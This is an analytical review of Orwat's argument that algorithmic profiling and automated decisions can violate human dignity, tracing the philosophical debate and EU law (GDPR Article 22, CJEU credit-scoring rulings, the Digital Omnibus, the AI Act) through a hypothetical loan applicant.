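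Orwat cites Lippert-Rasmussen only to show that the question is controversial. Eidelson objects that Lippert-Rasmussen's definition turns a particular wrong against a person into a general duty to be careful with evidence. A weather forecaster who ignores a barometer also breaches that duty, but does not disrespect anybody. Munch and Knudsen find this objection persuasive but think Eidelson's own account fails too, since wrongfully locking someone up disregards their autonomy without necessarily disregarding their individuality. They propose treating people as agents, sometimes individually and sometimes as members of a group that acts together. Orwat therefore relies on a duty whose defenders disagree about what it requires.

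The German philosopher Wilfried Hinsch gives the most direct defence of profiling in a chapter of *Fairness and Nondiscrimination in AI Systems* (2022), edited by Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues. Hinsch argues that all knowledge of people is statistical, including knowledge of friends. Anyone who objects to being judged by their group would, to be consistent, also have to object to being judged by their past, and nobody could live by that rule. He adds that programmers write profiling software consciously and explicitly, so others can monitor it more easily than human intuition. Because it also handles many variables at once, it may be procedurally fairer than human judgement.

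Hinsch limits his defence of accurate profiles by drawing on Aristotle's idea of equity, the virtue of departing from a general rule when it plainly gives the wrong result. He holds that decision-makers must not apply a profile to someone's disadvantage if they know, or could easily find out, that it does not fit the person. Anna's lender would breach this duty if her bank statements clearly showed that she was a good risk. The duty is wider than Eidelson's in that it also covers evidence unrelated to how Anna has used her autonomy, such as a rich aunt's guarantee of the loan.

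Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, give reasons to doubt Hinsch's claim that software is easier to monitor. Adding a single data point to the training set can completely change some models' predictions, and a tiny change in the input can reverse a result. The claim therefore holds for a printed scoring table but is much weaker for a complex model that learns from data.

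Their own proposal comes closest to what Orwat needs. They accept that every rule has exceptions, but argue that a decider must not presume that a rule fits the person concerned, however accurate it is on average. The decider must take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and must take more care when the decision could do more harm. They ask how far the rule takes the individual's circumstances into account, how uncertain the result remains and how serious the harm would be. More data cannot remove all the uncertainty, because a person can always act differently from those who resembled them. A person can also invoke the right without proving that the rule was wrong in their case, which would be hardly possible for a refused borrower like Anna to prove.

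Cen and Raghavan trace this right to a form of dignity that requires recognising what is particular to each person, but they consider a right to dignity too abstract to apply on its own. Their framework avoids Schauer's objection because it regulates the use of generalisations without banning them. But it sets no threshold, so a lender could agree that a 20% risk leaves much uncertainty about Anna, and that being denied a mortgage would hurt her more than being denied a store card, and still refuse her to protect its own money.

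### Opaque categories and causes

Ordinary rules, such as an age limit for pilots, also generalise about people, but Orwat considers algorithmic generalisation worse because it is harder to scrutinise. Authorities communicate an age limit clearly, so researchers and the public can ask whether age affects the ability to fly, whether the evidence supports the limit and whether society wants such a rule. People usually cannot understand the categories that machine learning produces well enough to debate them in this way, so an unfounded correlation may go on degrading people unnoticed.

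Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, develops a similar contrast. She says that good criteria are stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable, and that AI makes these standards effectively impossible to meet. Her examples of incomprehensible inputs include mouse movements and single pixels. A pupil who knows that a university selects by grades can work for better grades, but a loan applicant rejected for their mouse movements cannot plan around the rule. Wachter also finds that groups defined by such inputs do not fit the usual legal idea of discrimination as ranking some people above others, which confirms that Hellman's test offers them little help.

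Openness lets people dispute a rule, but it doesn't give them control by itself, since a pilot who reaches the age limit cannot become younger. The ability to dispute the rule supports Orwat's conditional thesis better than his claim that generalisation is problematic in itself, because the wrong then depends on whether anyone can examine and challenge the generalisation.

Orwat also draws on the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that existing transparency rules at best let people learn which correlations or classifications they might fall under, and that the result can still seem arbitrary to them. In his view, protecting dignity means letting people learn the causes, not merely the correlations, before anyone acts on the analysis. By this standard, if a lender found that people who apply after midnight default more often, it could not refuse them until it could explain why they do.

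Hinsch disagrees with Zarsky, arguing that a good predictor need not cause what it predicts, so the lender may use the time of the application if the correlation is sound. This seems right about prediction, but Zarsky's concern is what the lender owes the person it refuses. Still, Zarsky's demand is very strict. It would rule out much ordinary lending, because lenders rarely know the causes of default and human loan officers do not know them either. Relying on causes does not guarantee fairness either. If employers have kept a group in badly paid work, low income may really cause its members to default, and a lender who relies on income passes that disadvantage on.

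In his conclusions, Orwat asks for less than Zarsky does. He objects to proxies with no "comprehensible connection" to the goal, and mentions causal explanation as one of several possible forms of justification. This weaker demand is easier to defend. The lender would have to give Anna a reason she can understand and contest, but would not first have to prove what makes people default.

### The data dilemma

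A lender that wants to treat Anna as an individual needs to know more about her. Her bank statements show that she pays her rent, but they may also show donations to a church, a union subscription and payments to a therapist. Orwat recognises that companies threaten informational self-determination if they avoid crude generalisations by collecting data about how people have shaped their lives. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition makes this problem worse, because a company that buys data on a large scale has a lot of relevant information reasonably available. Eidelson's definition is less demanding because it covers only evidence of a person's own choices, but such evidence can be very private.

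Orwat argues that people should control their own data and profiles. Anna could then decide whether to show her statements, and the lender would have to consider what she offers. This works well for someone who wants to correct a bad score, but less well once disclosure becomes normal, because lenders can draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose. Suppose 500 of the 600 applicants with clean records disclose them, while the other 100 prefer to keep theirs private and would default at the same 5% rate. There are now 500 applicants without a disclosed record, of whom 175 (35%) would default, so the lender refuses them all. The 100 formally control their data but can keep it private only by giving up the loan. To protect them, lawmakers would have to limit what lenders may ask for and what they may infer from a refusal to answer.

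Orwat adds that human decision-makers may be necessary because they can gather further information and judge the particular situation. Schauer's objection applies to them too, since a loan officer also generalises and may be prejudiced. But Cen and Raghavan point out that a judge can consider an unexpected fact, such as a defendant's dependants, while most models accept only the inputs their developers chose. Similarly, Anna could explain to a loan officer that she moved twice because her landlord sold the house. However, talking to every applicant would cost much of the money that the lender saves by scoring, and officers who are free to ask anything can intrude on people's privacy as much as a database can.

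Orwat doesn't say which evidence counts as adequate or who has to provide it. A modest version of his answer would let applicants volunteer evidence, require the lender to consider it, and reserve fuller human review for decisions that affect someone's home or livelihood. Anna could then have her own evidence considered without having to disclose her whole life, but applicants with no evidence to offer would still be judged by their group's statistics.

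## Automated decisions, profiling and consent in European law

Anna's bank statements can help her only if the lender's procedure allows them to be considered, and a fully automated procedure may not. Orwat takes this objection from the American legal scholars Danielle Citron and Margot Kaminski. Software that sorts people into categories ignores everything else about them. If people can no longer express their individuality, the decision violates their dignity, because it treats them as objects on the basis of a few characteristics. On this view, human discretion and rights of appeal are needed to recognise the person as an individual as well as to catch errors.

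Citron adds that people can consider mitigating circumstances and interpret vague terms. Suppose a benefits office cuts payments to anyone who misses an appointment "without good cause". A program can register the absence, but an official can find out that the claimant was in hospital and decide whether that is a good cause.

Orwat reports that the German legal scholars Mario Martini and David Nink are less worried by automation. They hold that analysing personal data by algorithm does not necessarily disregard someone's status as a subject. In their view, an automated administrative decision does so only when it has adverse consequences and the person has no appropriate way to defend themselves. The usual safeguard is for the authority to disclose that the decision was automated, explain the main reasons on request, and let the person state their view and obtain a review if necessary.

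Orwat does not choose between these positions. Martini and Nink's position fits his conditional thesis better, because it makes the injury to dignity depend on a missing safeguard. But their test leaves it to the people refused to object. Suppose 80 of the 800 good payers whom Anna's lender refuses object, and the lender corrects all 80 cases. The other 720 still have no loan. The lender has arguably respected those who knew they could object and didn't, but not those who never learned that software had made the decision.

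### Profiles and dominance

A right to contest a decision works best against mistakes, but Orwat is also concerned about accurate profiles. He describes AI systems that infer emotions, character traits, mental states or political views, which organisations can use to select job applicants or estimate who will drop out of university. Researchers have also tried to predict when people will die. He concedes that little is known about how widely organisations use such systems.

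A comprehensive profile imposes an external image on a person. Orwat argues that others then determine the person's options and even whether the person sees themselves as, for instance, healthy or normal. He therefore considers even "accurate" profiles problematic if they suppress informational self-determination.

Suppose a university correctly places a student in a group of whom 60% drop out, and refuses her a demanding course for that reason. She cannot show that the estimate is wrong, but she can object that the university decided what kind of student she is before she could show otherwise. However, a single forecast about her studies describes far less than her whole personality, and the German court has never given people full control over their image. This part of the argument therefore applies much more to broad profiles used in many areas of life than to a narrow score.

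A profile also does more harm when its owner has power over the person it describes. Orwat assumes that the state always dominates the people it decides about, because they can neither negotiate its rules nor avoid them. Private companies can come closer to this position by writing their rules into software, which normally blocks the exceptions a clerk could make in a case nobody foresaw. But fixed rules also stop clerks from favouring their friends, so automation hurts applicants mainly where nobody can correct a bad result.

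Platforms add to this dominance through network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. A trader can hardly leave a marketplace that has nearly all the customers. AI can also detect dependence and weakness in apparently trivial data. A lender that infers from someone's online activity that they urgently need money can charge them more. More accurate inferences make this easier to do and so lead to worse treatment, which supports Orwat's claim that removing errors is not enough.

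For contracts between private parties, Orwat cites a 1990 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court about a commercial agent. The court held that even where people are free to decide with whom and on what terms they sign a contract, the conditions for free self-determination must actually exist. The decision is useful to him because the object formula does not directly apply to private parties. He concludes cautiously that growing dominance "can tend to restrict" dignity and the free development of personality.

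### When consent counts

If Anna agrees to automated scoring, the lender can argue that she has accepted the treatment. Orwat grants that consent can make otherwise impermissible treatment permissible, but only under conditions he takes from the philosopher Emma Bullock. People must consent voluntarily and have alternatives. They must also understand the data processing, the decision and the consequences, and be capable of making such a choice.

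Consent to data processing often fails these conditions. Companies write long privacy policies in legal language, do not negotiate them, and design screens that steer people towards agreeing. People who depend on a platform have little choice. Even a careful reader can't foresee what a company will later infer by combining their data with other sources, and nobody can understand criteria that a self-learning system has yet to develop. AI can also produce new knowledge about people who were never asked for consent, so better consent forms would not protect them.

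The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't always require consent. Companies may also process personal data for their "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests outweigh these. Orwat sees the growing use of this basis as one reason consent is losing its value. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), EU governments now want to confirm that companies can use it to train AI on personal data, with a right to object. A right to object protects only people who know about the processing and take action.

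Better information and real alternatives could fix many of these defects, but they would not resolve Fahmy's doubt that consent can ever excuse disrespectful treatment. Orwat thinks this doubt probably also applies to nearly complete profiles that the person cannot control. The doubt is in tension with the Kantian tests he uses, which depend on whether a person could consent. The two are consistent if consent is necessary for respectful treatment but not always sufficient. In that case, a lender could not defend a degrading rule by showing that the applicant had agreed to it.

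### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22, the GDPR's main safeguard against automated decisions, restricts those that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing in decisions that assess human behaviour. Article 15 of the EU's Data Protection Directive extended the restriction to other decisions in 1995.

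Orwat cites a German commentary on the directive by Ulrich Dammann and Spiros Simitis. They explain that a computer assessing someone's personality from stored data alone would ignore the person's individuality and degrade them to a mere object of computer operations. This is close to the German object formula, so when Orwat judges Article 22 by how well it serves dignity, he is using an idea already familiar in European data protection law.

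There are three exceptions. A company or authority may fully automate a decision about a person if this is necessary for a contract with them, if EU or national law authorises it, or if they explicitly consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

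On paper, this gives Anna roughly what Martini and Nink ask for. Orwat doubts that it still protects dignity, for several reasons:

- The exceptions are extensive. Popescu Ljungholm (2026), in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making*, likewise considers the contract exception broad enough for most automated decisions on credit, insurance and employment.
- Companies must give information about the "logic involved", but it was unclear whether this includes the decision criteria or the risk of discrimination.
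- Many lawyers read the article only as a right to intervene in individual cases. People would then have to discover the automated decision and justify their request, which may deter them from using a right meant to protect their dignity.

The word "solely" is also hard to apply. If a bank employee signs off 240 scores in an eight-hour day, at two minutes each, it is debatable whether a human has decided anything. Europe's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2017 that require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token, but applicants rarely find out how long anyone spent on their file.

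Popescu Ljungholm takes up Claudio Sarra's warning that the AI Act could make this worse. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a company might use the overseer's presence to argue that its decisions are no longer solely automated. A rule meant to protect people would then deprive them of the protection of Article 22. Her claim that any formal human participation has this effect is too strong, given the guidelines and the case law since 2023, but a company can still exploit the uncertainty.

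### Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice

The first important ruling came on 7 December 2023, five months before Orwat's article appeared, though he does not discuss it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to the agency, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. It also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it.

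This answers much of Orwat's complaint that the prohibition had shrunk to a right of intervention. It also makes it harder for a lender to avoid the article by having an employee pass on an agency's score. However, the exceptions remain, and the article still does not cover a lender whose staff really do weigh other evidence.

The second ruling, of 27 February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the person must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that relies on trade secrets must submit them to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Rijo reports that an Austrian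 court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

Anna could now learn, for example, that she would have received the loan if she had moved house only once. This would help her correct a false entry or challenge the result, but it would not tell her why moving house should count against a borrower, or how often the system is wrong about people like her. Orwat wants people to receive a justification for the criteria, and an explanation of how a rule worked is only part of that.

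Popescu Ljungholm objects that both rulings help only people who have already been harmed and who have the resources and stamina to go to court. This is true of the two claimants, but credit agencies across the EU now have to take both judgments into account. Ignoring Article 22 can also be expensive. Rijo connects the article with an €825 million fine for Uber.

### A pending amendment

Article 22 had not been amended by early December 2026, but changes are under discussion. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. It would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed in the three exceptional cases. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

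The Council, which represents the member states, first dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Part of it later returned in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June. The explanatory text again refers to a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but also states that a company may automate a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Anna can now argue that automation was unnecessary because a loan officer could have assessed her. The amendment would remove this argument, though she could still demand human intervention and contest the result.

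The same draft would let companies refuse requests for access to personal data if they can show abusive intent. Most people discover automated decisions through such requests, as Rijo notes, and Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights as workers. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

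The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February, and the two cannot negotiate until then. The United Kingdom has already gone further and, since February 2026, has generally allowed significant automated decisions with safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data.

### The AI Act's prohibitions

The GDPR regulates how organisations reach decisions, while the AI Act also bans some practices outright. Orwat points out that the Act justifies its bans partly by the protection of dignity. They cover:

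- certain forms of social scoring;
- subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the exploitation of weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation;
- systems that infer emotions at work or in education;
- biometric systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation;
- certain uses of remote biometric identification by the police, with many exceptions.

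These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left the bans in place. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the amendments keep the law's main provisions and add a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people.

The banned practices overlap with Orwat's concerns about external images and companies that exploit weakness. But none of the bans depends on a person's ability to understand or contest a decision, which is central to his argument. The ban on inferring emotions also varies by setting: it applies to an employer who uses such a system on staff but not to a shop that uses one on customers, although the shop might break the ban on manipulation.

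Teo (2025), in *Human dignity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, finds the role of dignity in the Act "unclear and inconsistent" and questions whether the Act can deal with new threats from AI. The passages on dignity that Orwat cites support her first point, because they come from the recitals, which explain the law but impose no duties of their own.

Popescu Ljungholm looks for a firmer basis in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects dignity in its first article and ranks above ordinary EU legislation. She argues that both the GDPR and the AI Act fall short of the Charter's standards. Relying on the Charter would suit Orwat better than relying on German constitutional law, which does not bind the EU's courts. However, the Court of Justice decided the two credit cases by interpreting the GDPR, and neither judgment provides a test for when an automated decision violates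 dignity.

Kgomosotho (2025), in *Analysing the EU AI Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, finds that the Act relies mainly on technical requirements and so only supports existing equality law. A Dutch case shows that equality law can work without the Act. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights applied the EU's directive on equal treatment in employment and found that Facebook's algorithm had unlawfully discriminated against women. The algorithm had shown advertisements for secretaries to audiences that were 85% to 97% female, and those for mechanics to audiences that were 96% male. Two campaigning organisations brought the case, since a woman who never saw the advertisement for mechanics could hardly have complained.

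### Open questions and reception

Orwat closes with five questions for people who interpret the law or design these systems. He asks which profiles are so comprehensive that others determine a person's image, where discrimination is so serious that no residual risk is tolerable, and what consideration and justification decision-makers owe individuals. He also asks what people need in order to influence decisions and profiles, including help from institutions, and how to protect groups and third parties who do not know they are affected.

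The article has had little visible discussion so far, and no sustained critique of it appears to have been published. Ozkul, who edited the issue in which it appeared, summarises it in two paragraphs of the editorial, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethnic, Religious, and Gender‐Based Discrimination* (2024), and highlights its view that dignity has several dimensions, but does not assess its argument. The most serious objections to the article come from writers such as Schauer and Hinsch, who were discussing statistical generalisation and profiling more broadly.
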